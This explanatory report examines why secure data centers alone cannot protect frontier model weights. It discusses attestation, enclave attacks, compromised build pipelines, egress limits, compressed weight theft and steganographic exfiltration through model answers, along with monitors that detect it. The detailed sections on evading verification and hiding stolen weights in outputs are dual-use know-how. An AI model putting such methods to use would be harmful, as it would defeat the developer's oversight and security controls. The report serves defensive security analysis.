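# Why secure data centers alone do not protect frontier AI models

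## What is being protected, and who controls each layer

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and run them for customers in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips called accelerators. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, monitoring or safety restrictions.

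Cost explains much of the concern about theft, because a thief avoids the expense of training a model and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

One response is to harden the data center with guards, encrypted hardware and strict network limits. If this made it very secure, what could an attacker still steal or sabotage, and through whom?

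The infrastructure layer is the data center and whatever its operator controls: the building, hardware, firmware (the low-level software inside each device), network and cloud management software. The developer's own systems are the AI company's accounts, laptops, code, internal tools, staff, AI agents and suppliers. This report tests two claims. The first is that infrastructure security is necessary, because a developer cannot make up for a weak data center by securing its own systems. The second is that infrastructure security cannot replace security in the developer's own systems, because those systems hold some of the valuable assets and the means of reaching the rest.

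### The assets and where copies sit

The weights are the obvious target. They take up terabytes, and a developer could in principle keep them in one guarded place, but the model has to be present wherever people use or work on it. RAND distinguishes five such settings: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service for customers, and deployments where a separate organization runs the model. RAND also mentions unplanned copies, including backups, local copies that research teams keep, and copies a researcher meant to be temporary. The security team may not know these exist.

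Developers add to the number of copies by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during or after training. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that hardware in the newest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints often. A checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much as the finished model, so frequent saving gives thieves more to steal. RAND counts leftover checkpoints among the copies that organizations forget.

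Training code is mostly kept outside the data center, on engineers' machines, in code repositories and in the build pipeline (the systems that turn source code into approved, signed software). RAND considered a model's architecture (its structure before training begins) harder to secure than its weights. A description of the architecture is far smaller than the weights, and many more people need to know it.

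Algorithmic insights are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Unlike weights, which developers can centralize, insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

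The keys that need protection include those that decrypt the weights, the passwords and login tokens that admit staff, and the keys that sign software as genuine. A careful developer stores them in a dedicated key management system, though RAND cites cases at Toyota and Microsoft in which employees had left credentials in public code repositories. Many experts think an attacker could never leak whole weights through a chip's stray electrical signals, because the file is too big and the channel too slow, but a key is small enough to leak this way. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, the emergency or legal-compliance rights that let a few people, sometimes in departments with little technical training, reach every relevant key.

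Unlike the other assets, the integrity of training is threatened by tampering rather than theft. An attacker who alters the training data or code could change how the finished model behaves. RAND left this kind of sabotage outside its study, but Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a major threat. Anyone with write access to the data, code or settings of a training run could carry it out. Because developers take much of their data from public sources or commercial suppliers, some tampering could happen before the data reaches the data center.

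### The four zones of an AI data center

NIST Special Publication 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson published in July 2026, adapts a layout that NIST drew up for scientific supercomputers. It covers only the computing environment, which it divides into four zones, and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and personnel to separate work.

The computing zone holds the accelerators that train models and answer requests. While a model runs, a working copy of its weights sits in fast memory beside each chip. The data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and finished weights. It also draws data from storage systems elsewhere and may share models with outside parties.

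The access zone connects the system to the outside world. It authenticates users and administrators, gives them command lines and web portals, and moves data in and out through dedicated transfer machines. It usually also hosts the AI gateway, the software that routes customers' requests to the right servers. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, allot storage and network capacity, manage identities, schedule jobs and watch the logs. This zone also connects to a small controller on each server, which lets an administrator restart the machine or change its firmware without going through the operating system.

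A customer's prompt enters through the AI gateway and goes to the computing zone, and the model's answer comes back as text. The customer never accesses the weights directly, although the answers carry some information about them. An engineer at the developer logs in through the access zone and submits a training job to a scheduler in the management zone. The job then reads data and checkpoints from storage and loads them onto the accelerators. An intruder with her login could take the same routine steps and pass every check.

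That is why Guo and Tomlinson consider firewalls and private network connections often inadequate against stolen credentials and insiders. An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, whether by choice or because someone tricked or forced them. Guo and Tomlinson extend the term to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because developers now give these programs their own access. They recommend a "zero trust" design, in which every user, device and program has to prove its identity continually. That helps, but someone still has to issue the identities and decide what each one may do, and for a frontier model that is usually the developer.

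### Who controls what under each kind of ownership

Many developers rent accelerators from "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting them out. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among their customers. The contract divides responsibilities between the operator and the developer. In *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, CoreWeave, a large neocloud, makes the client responsible for its software, its data, any guest operating system, its firewall settings and the access layer. CoreWeave is responsible for the physical, network, compute and platform layers. In NIST's terms, the operator supplies most of the computing and storage zones, and the developer decides who may log in to use them.

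Frontier developers tend to take on more responsibility than this. Nanos and colleagues report that they rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the operator's software in between, and generally give the operator only read-only access. This is a sensible precaution against a careless or hostile operator, but it leaves the developer with more to get right. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* makes a customer with direct hardware access responsible for securing the operating system, the chip drivers, the data and the weights. Cisco sells products for those jobs, but its division of responsibility matches CoreWeave's.

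A developer that owns its data center takes on both sets of duties. It can then apply one security policy to everything from the loading dock to researchers' laptops, which is a real advantage, but it no longer has an outside operator that is independent of its management. Owning the data center also does not make its staff accounts, code or suppliers any safer. For example, its employees are just as vulnerable to phishing.

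Some cloud companies also develop AI models. Google designs its own accelerators, sells cloud computing and trains the Gemini models. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers, in which users want privacy, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want to keep malicious code out of their facilities. Google is both owner and operator for its own models, though outside tenants may still share the infrastructure. A developer that rents from a company like Google has to trust a competitor with the infrastructure layer.

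In practice the arrangements overlap, because the largest AI companies now use several suppliers at once and so depend on infrastructure of uneven quality. Each company probably reaches all of its suppliers' sites through the same staff accounts and code, so a compromise on the company's side could spread to sites that have nothing else in common.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study offers a common scale for all this. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector here is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. The researchers included most of them because they found evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system.

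The researchers also defined five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), which describe an attacker's resources and skill, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales and add a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights.

| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
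| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

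Insider threats first appear at OC3, so SL2 gives a company no assurance against its own staff. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it thought nobody could yet build one. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker.

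A security level applies to the whole system around the weights, so a data center alone cannot meet one. At SL1, the only physical measure on RAND's list is to use a cloud provider's data center. Most of the other measures concern the developer's passwords, software updates, permissions and staff training.

The available ratings of real companies are rough. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 because it assumed that around 1,000 employees at these companies could interact with the weights in their daily work, a number that a more secure data center would not reduce. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited somewhat more favorable security reviews. According to a summary of that story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies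 at or just below level 3. That is thin sourcing for a precise rating, but if it is about right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out a capable government.

### Which routes each party can close

RAND's definitions make it possible to sort its nine categories roughly by who can close them, though RAND did not do so itself. In the table, distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

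| RAND's category (number of vectors) | Who can close it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Mostly the operator | Guards, locks and tamper-resistant hardware protect the site; offices and traveling laptops fall to the developer |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Mostly the operator | Covers isolated networks, leaked signals and wiretaps, but also eavesdropping on the developer's staff |
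| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Mostly the developer | Most people with a reason to reach the weights hold accounts that the developer issued |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Mostly the developer | Stray copies, wrong settings and neglected login routes; operators make configuration errors too |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Mostly the developer | Flawed machine-learning software, malicious prompts and distillation; the operator can help with chips and firmware |
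| Running unauthorized code (4) | Both | Each has to update the software it runs |
| Undermining access control (4) | Both | Each runs login and encryption systems, often on other companies' products |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Both | The operator buys hardware and building services; the developer buys software and imports outside code |
| Human intelligence (5) | Both | An attacker can bribe, blackmail or plant staff at either company |

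On this sorting, 10 of the 38 vectors fall mainly to the operator, 12 mainly to the developer and 16 to both. The counts don't measure how often attackers use each method, and a reasonable person could move a category or two. A firmer conclusion seems to be that the operator cannot fully close even one category alone. Even physical access, which seems most clearly the operator's responsibility, includes in RAND's list somebody copying a laptop in a hotel room, as well as a military takeover, which neither company could prevent. A perfect data center would not close the developer's categories, and RAND states that more spending against one category does not compensate for gaps in another, because different kinds of attack can each offer an independent path to the weights.

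The developer cannot secure the model alone either, because flawless accounts and code may not protect it on a compromised machine. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 cloud providers between April and July 2026, using only weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years. On some systems they could view information about other customers or read their data, and the exposed customers included banks, AI labs and one national intelligence agency. The providers fixed the faults after they were notified. Many of the findings concern customers who share machines, so they apply less directly to a frontier developer that rents whole ones. But the testers also found server management networks that operators had left open. Those networks connect to controllers that can rewrite a machine's firmware, and Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious firmware can bypass many ordinary security controls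 and survive a complete reinstall of the operating system.

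## Encrypted computing hardware and the release of decryption keys

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to untrustworthy machines of this kind. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or a network cable, but an accelerator must compute on unencrypted numbers, so a running model's weights sit decrypted in memory. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for AI at full scale. Confidential computing instead decrypts the data only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's own operating system cannot read.

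A paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sets out design rules for protecting a model with confidential computing, which RAND strongly recommends for SL4 and SL5. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. The researchers also reported that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use.

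### From power-on to decrypted weights

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a server goes through roughly these steps before it can run the model:

1. As the server starts, a root of trust checks the boot software. The root of trust is a hardware component with a secret key, and the rest of the machine's security depends on it. It records a hash of each piece of low-level software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
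2. The operator's host program loads the enclave software, and the hardware hashes that as well. The result is the enclave's measurement.
3. The chip signs an attestation, a report of these measurements, with a key that traces back to the hardware. The report also contains a fresh public key from the enclave.
4. A key server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
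5. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The host program passes the message along but cannot open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The enclave software is not secret. It is a general-purpose loader that can serve many models, and it must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them.

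Accelerators complicate the last step because they are separate chips. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features. In one arrangement, the main processor's enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, which decrypts them again in its private memory. If an accelerator lacks these features, designers have to attach it to the processor's enclave and send it the data unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede is "not airtight". Their paper also leaves out the high-speed links between accelerators, which is a significant gap because a frontier model normally runs across many of them.

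### What the hardware guarantees, and against whom

Someone who steals disks from the data center gets only encrypted weights. They could keep the disks in case they later obtain the key or the encryption is broken, but they cannot run the model until then. Another tenant on the same machine cannot read the enclave's memory, even after breaking into the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among customers. An administrator at the cloud company, or an intruder who has taken over its systems, could control the operating system, network and storage and still not see the weights. Either could shut the service down, however, because enclaves do not guarantee availability.

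All this assumes that the hardware and its firmware have no serious flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a review by Google and Intel of TDX, Intel's technology for turning a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The reviewers found one vulnerability that let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine and four that leaked confidential memory from TDX's own firmware. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. Earlier reviews had also found flaws, so these are probably not the last.

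Even with perfect hardware, an attestation identifies the software without showing that it behaves well. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service with its firewall off, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the signed report had gone out. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that running software in an enclave does not by itself restrict what the software sends over the network. The people who approve the software have to check for such problems.

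The guarantee also covers only the copy of the weights in the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restrict their design to running a finished model and warn that insecure backups could defeat it. Unless the developer also trains inside an enclave, the weights exist unencrypted before the developer prepares them for the protected service. According to Gekker and colleagues, most current work does not cover training, although training systems hold checkpoints and unpublished research as well as weights.

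### When the developer approves bad software

The developer of a frontier model normally decides which measurements go on the approved list, signs the software, and controls the key server. The cloud company is responsible for running genuine hardware and truthfully reporting what is on it. Swidowski and colleagues say explicitly that customers can hire another company to verify attestations but must decide for themselves whether the environment is trustworthy enough.

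Suppose a developer rents machines from a careful operator, follows all the steps above, and updates its enclave software every couple of weeks. An attacker gains control of the developer's build server, perhaps with a stolen login. The engineers have reviewed the source code and it is clean, but while compiling it, the build server adds a few instructions that send pieces of the decrypted weights out over the connection the enclave uses to answer customers.

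The developer's release system hashes the finished software, signs it and adds the hash to the approved list, as usual. When the operator starts the new version, the root of trust verifies that the boot software is genuine, the enclave's measurement matches the approved hash, and the chip signs an accurate report. The key server finds the measurement on its list and releases the key. The enclave then decrypts the weights and begins to leak them. Every check passes because the checks test only whether the approved software is running.

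The enclave's isolation even hinders the defenders here, because the operator cannot look inside. The outgoing traffic is also encrypted, as usual. A cap on outgoing data might slow or expose the theft, but that is a separate protection with its own weaknesses.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for a supply chain attack. They also describe a more direct attack that needs no malicious software. If the developer keeps its key server in its Amazon cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can find the encrypted weights in storage, give himself permission to use the key, and decrypt the weights outside any enclave. Anyone allowed to edit the key server's access policy can in effect decrypt the model. An attacker can also exploit an old version of the enclave software with a known flaw if the developer has forgotten to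 remove it from the approved list.

The hardware still helps, even against threats inside the developer. If every use of the weights went through an enclave, the logins of most of the roughly 1,000 employees in Dean's estimate would no longer be enough to steal the weights. An attacker would need someone who can change or approve the enclave software or edit the key policy, perhaps a few dozen people. This is a large improvement, but all of those people still work for the developer or hold accounts that it issued.

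### The design rules and who has to follow them

Pattern Labs and Anthropic address many of their rules to whoever implements the system, without assigning them to particular companies. If the developer builds the enclave software and holds the keys, the rules divide between the companies roughly as follows.

| Design rule | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|
| Protect the hardware's signing keys and measure software correctly | Operator and chip maker |
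| Restrict the cloud staff's access to machines and to the administration interfaces | Operator |
| Confirm that an enclave is genuine when it starts | Operator's host program |
| Install fixes for newly published hardware and firmware flaws | Both |
| Give the other parties the source code and a way to check the finished software against it | Both |
| Keep outside code in the enclave to a minimum and audit what remains | Developer |
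| Secure the build environment and the engineers' workstations | Developer |
| Never release keys to an enclave in debugging mode | Developer |
| Limit who can use the decryption key and who can edit its access policy | Developer |
| Withdraw approval from retired enclave software | Developer |
| Log every decryption and avoid reusing one key for too many copies | Developer |

The developer also decides where to put the key server, and each option has a drawback. A cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use and often supports enclaves directly, but the cloud company could then technically use the key, which defeats much of the purpose. If the developer runs a key server on its own machine, it has to write software that validates attestations correctly, which the paper calls a challenging task with "potential security pitfalls". The paper says this option eliminates the risk of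 an attacker editing the policy. That seems right for an attacker who has only the cloud account, but someone who controls the developer's key server could presumably change its rules too.

The developer can also put the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. According to the paper, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It would stop the administrator who edits a policy in a cloud account, but not the compromised build server in the example, because the malicious software would run in the same enclave as the key. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which gives an intruder fewer opportunities to request the key.

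### Physical attacks on enclaves

Three attacks published since September 2025 undermine attestation. In each, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the same weakness. Server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. This creates recognizable patterns that an interposer can exploit.

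The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitored memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interfered with that traffic by redirecting memory addresses, which let the researchers read and write protected data. Intel (2025) acknowledged that both attacks could expose the keys its SGX enclaves use to prove that they are genuine. Battering RAM also worked against AMD's equivalent technology. KU Leuven said its device cost less than 50 euros. It also said the attack left no trace and required only limited access to a server's motherboard, for example through maintenance staff.

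*TEE.fail* extended the WireTap attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built equipment for under $1,000 and used it to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They had to modify the machine's operating system, but a hostile operator could do that easily. With the key, they could sign false attestations for any computer. They also reused a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different machine, which let them run AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's check.

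The chip makers replied that they do not claim these products stop physical attacks. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it said that an integrity feature on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes a software update to the processor cannot fix the memory encryption, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

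The makers' position is consistent, but it weakens one of the main selling points of enclaves, which is that they are supposed to protect customers from the operator. The operator's technicians can open the servers. Enclaves still make an attack hard for a hostile administrator working remotely, but they may not stop a hostile technician who has a circuit board and some help from the software side. Guards, cameras and locked racks therefore remain necessary even with enclaves.

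An attacker could also use forged attestations to get the key to the weights from the developer's key server. He could buy a server, extract its attestation key at leisure, and then make an unprotected computer look like an enclave running approved software. A key server that accepts any genuine Intel chip would send him the key to the weights. He would also need the encrypted weights, but developers may store those less carefully because they are encrypted. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in physically secure places, which would require the developer to keep a correct list of them. That should be easier for a frontier developer, which knows which data centers it rents, than for the open blockchain networks on which the researchers demonstrated several of their attacks. Intel also revoked certificates after the TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that issued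 fake attestations, but a key server with an outdated revocation list would still accept those attestations.

Some of these attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret underlying attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor.

### Reproducible builds, public logs and split approval

A defender of infrastructure security could reply that approval need not depend on trusting the developer. Outsiders could rebuild the enclave software, a public log could show every approved version, and a rule could prevent any single person or company from approving a version alone. These measures would each help against the compromised build server, to different degrees.

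With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces bit-for-bit identical software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that one party build the enclave software and the others rebuild it and compare the results. In the example, a second team or the cloud operator would have compiled the clean source code on a separate machine and obtained a different hash. This would have exposed the attack, as long as the key server did not accept the new version before the comparison was finished.

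The method assumes that the other builder has the source code, the same tools and enough computing power. If both builders download the same tampered tool, their results may match and both be bad. A rebuild also won't detect a malicious change to the source code itself, because every builder will reproduce it, so someone competent has to read and understand the code before approving it.

Few enclave projects get even as far as a matching rebuild. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 of them and could reproduce only 10, three of those with private help from the developers. For 88 projects, they lacked either the source code or an official version to compare with. Many obstacles were mundane. The researchers could match one version of a Microsoft framework only after its developers told them which folder the official build had used. Of 12 developers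 interviewed, one said that reproducibility was a priority. Most of the projects were open-source software for Intel's older SGX technology, and more than a quarter were academic, so the figures are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic do internally. They do suggest that neglect is a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty, and a company that cared enough could probably overcome it.

A developer may not want to show outsiders its code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes building the software inside another enclave, where the hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the private source code and build settings to the finished software. Outsiders can then check the link without seeing the code. *Kettle* (2026) describes a drawback of such attested builds, which shift trust to the enclave hardware and its chain of signatures. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can forge that kind of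 evidence. Someone also has to verify that the build enclave is genuine and audit the hidden source code.

Public logs address a different weakness, which is that someone could secretly approve a special version of the software for one server or one victim. The best-known working example is Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which runs AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a log that nobody can alter without detection, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears there. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it so that researchers can inspect it, though Apple still writes and signs all the code.

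Shiina and colleagues point out that a log's operator could show different histories to different readers, or replay an old one, so readers have to compare what they see or rely on outside witnesses. One remedy is to have someone else run the log, as in the design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which publishes approvals to a log run by an independent non-profit.

Logs also protect users' data better than they protect weights. A company that plans to spy on its users for years risks somebody eventually examining the logged software, but a thief needs the weights only once. In the worked example, the bad release would have appeared in the log as a routine update, and a researcher who took it apart two months later would have discovered a theft that nobody could reverse. Apple's user devices enforce the logging rule by blocking connections to unlogged software, whereas for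 weights the key server would have to enforce it, and the developer controls that server.

The most direct fix for that last problem would be to require two people with separate accounts to approve any change to the approved list or the key policy, so that one stolen administrator login would no longer be enough. The benefit depends on how independent the two approvals are. In the example, two managers who both looked at the output of the same build server would have signed the same bad hash, while two people who each rebuilt the software on separate systems would probably have noticed it. The developer would also have to apply the rule to emergency access, or an attacker would use that instead.

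An outside organization, such as the cloud operator, could give one of the approvals. This would do the most to reduce dependence on the developer, because an attacker would have to compromise two companies. But the outside organization would need access to the source code, and some cloud operators compete with the developer. It would also need staff who could evaluate the code as fast as the developer releases updates. If it signed updates without reviewing them, its approval would add delay and very little security. Even if it reviewed them carefully, the code would still be written by the developer's engineers and, increasingly, its AI agents, and a well-disguised malicious change could get past both companies.

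## Limits on what can leave the data center

An attacker whose malicious release gets past both companies' reviewers still has to move the weights out of the data center, which is hard to hide because the weights are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

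### How an egress limit works

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time. Equipment at the edge of the network counts the outgoing data and delays or blocks whatever exceeds the cap. A thief then needs at least this long to copy the weights:

time = size of the weights in bits / permitted rate in bits per second

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 16 bits. The file is 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 18.5 days.

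The extra days help only if somebody is watching for a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A very fast leak is over before people can intervene. A leak that lasts days or weeks gives the security team a chance to find it, and one that lasts months or years may yield a model no longer worth having.

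The cap has to apply to the whole site, because 10,000 servers each sending 10 megabits per second could together send the 2 terabytes in under three minutes. It also has to cover every exit, including the management network and covert channels, which IAPS lists alongside the main network. The same condition applies in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which examines how countries might verify a treaty on AI. Monitoring devices on the network have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

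The cap cannot be lower than the traffic customers need. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That is about 3 terabytes a day, or an average of 280 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the example model in 16 hours. A cap of 10 megabits per second would allow the service to reach fewer than 4 million of these users.

A developer could lower the cap by compressing the text before it leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced text to about 3 percent of its original size by having a model rewrite its answers more briefly and then compressing them with a language model. In the example, this would reduce the average traffic from 280 to about 8 megabits per second. However, customers would receive a shortened answer, and somebody would have to run a second model outside the boundary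 to decompress it. The paper also tests a method in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and revises its own solution using only the answers. This corrected some of the small model's mistakes, but on most of the tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the method isn't yet a substitute for sending text.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

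Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Eightfold compression would cut the transfer from 18.5 days to about 2.3. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how far thieves could take this compression. Companies already compress models to between a half and a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to run fast. A thief doesn't need that speed and can spend time and money repairing the model afterwards.

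The attacker in the study has taken over a server and can read the decrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. The defender has sized the network to match customer traffic and inspects everything that leaves, so the attacker has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts he controls, a technique called steganography.

To compress a model, the researchers split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns. The compressed file stores only the list and each match's position on it. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. They then rebuilt the approximate weights and briefly retrained the model to recover its lost quality.

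The researchers ran their main test on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model whose weights are public. Before compression, it scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25 percent. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, which is eightfold compression, the repaired model scored 55.5 percent. It scored 54.9 percent at 1.15 bits and 48.4 percent at 0.58 bits. The researchers call the 1.15-bit result 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training.

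The larger Qwen2-7B lost far more, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at sevenfold compression and to 48.5 percent at about elevenfold. The researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text as the smaller model, which may explain the difference. They suspect very large models are easier to compress, because they shrank the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.1 bits per parameter with little numerical error in the weights. But they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Eightfold compression therefore seems plausible for a frontier model, while the 160-fold figure for Llama is closer to speculation.

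Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take:

time in days = (model size × fraction left after compression) / (bits sent per user per day × number of fake users × share of those bits that can hide data)

They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake users, a hidden share of one tenth, and 32-fold compression, which is slightly more than the level at which Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points. These inputs give the following times.

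| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's main claim that compression cuts the theft from months to days matches the case with one image a day. With text alone, the fake users together provide a hidden channel about as fast as a dial-up modem. Adding one image a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, so the type of output matters more than compression here. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, so that its servers need to send only text.

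The attacker's estimated chance of success also depends heavily on a guess about how likely the defender is to detect the theft. The researchers assumed a 0.1 percent chance each day that the defender would notice it. On that assumption, compression raises the chance of stealing the weights through text from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. With a 1 percent daily chance of detection, the 83 percent would fall to about 15 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not account for how a busier attacker might be easier to notice, and that compression uses computing power on the hijacked servers, which could also expose the attacker.

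They tested three defences:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** They trained a model with a penalty that made rows of its weights less alike. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent.
- **Changing the weights regularly.** A developer can transform some of the weights in ways that leave the model's behavior the same, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with standard linear algebra. The researchers recovered a single layer cheaply, although relearning a whole model looked much harder.
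- **Watermarking.** They hid a 128-bit label in one layer to record where and when that copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after light retraining.

The paper prefers the watermark because it takes few resources and works, but it only helps a developer trace a copy that someone has already stolen. The paper did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose.

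### Finding weights hidden in answers

A defender who can detect the hidden data may not need such a low cap. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pick each token partly at random from the plausible candidates. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. An attacker who encodes data in the choice of tokens has to depart from those picks, and rerunning the model on the trusted machine can reveal the difference.

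Even uncompromised servers occasionally produce different outputs from the same input, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. Rinberg and colleagues devised a score for how likely it is that rounding explains a given mismatch. An isolated server replays a random sample of the logged answers and flags tokens whose mismatches rounding is unlikely to explain. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers calculated that an attacker avoiding detection could hide stolen data in less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity, which would slow the theft at least 200-fold. If a service sent out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The check takes fairly little compute, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one.

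The researchers assume that the verification server and the logs are intact, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will replay, and that the weights cannot leave by any other route. They say the method cannot protect weights by itself. For instance, it would not detect someone uploading them from a developer's laptop.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a monitor to catch a patient attacker who leaves little evidence in any one answer. It keeps a running score across answers, which rises when mismatches that rounding rarely causes appear too often. They set the chance of it ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only if the traffic resembles the trusted traffic used for calibration, so the developer needs a period when it knows the server has not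 been compromised.

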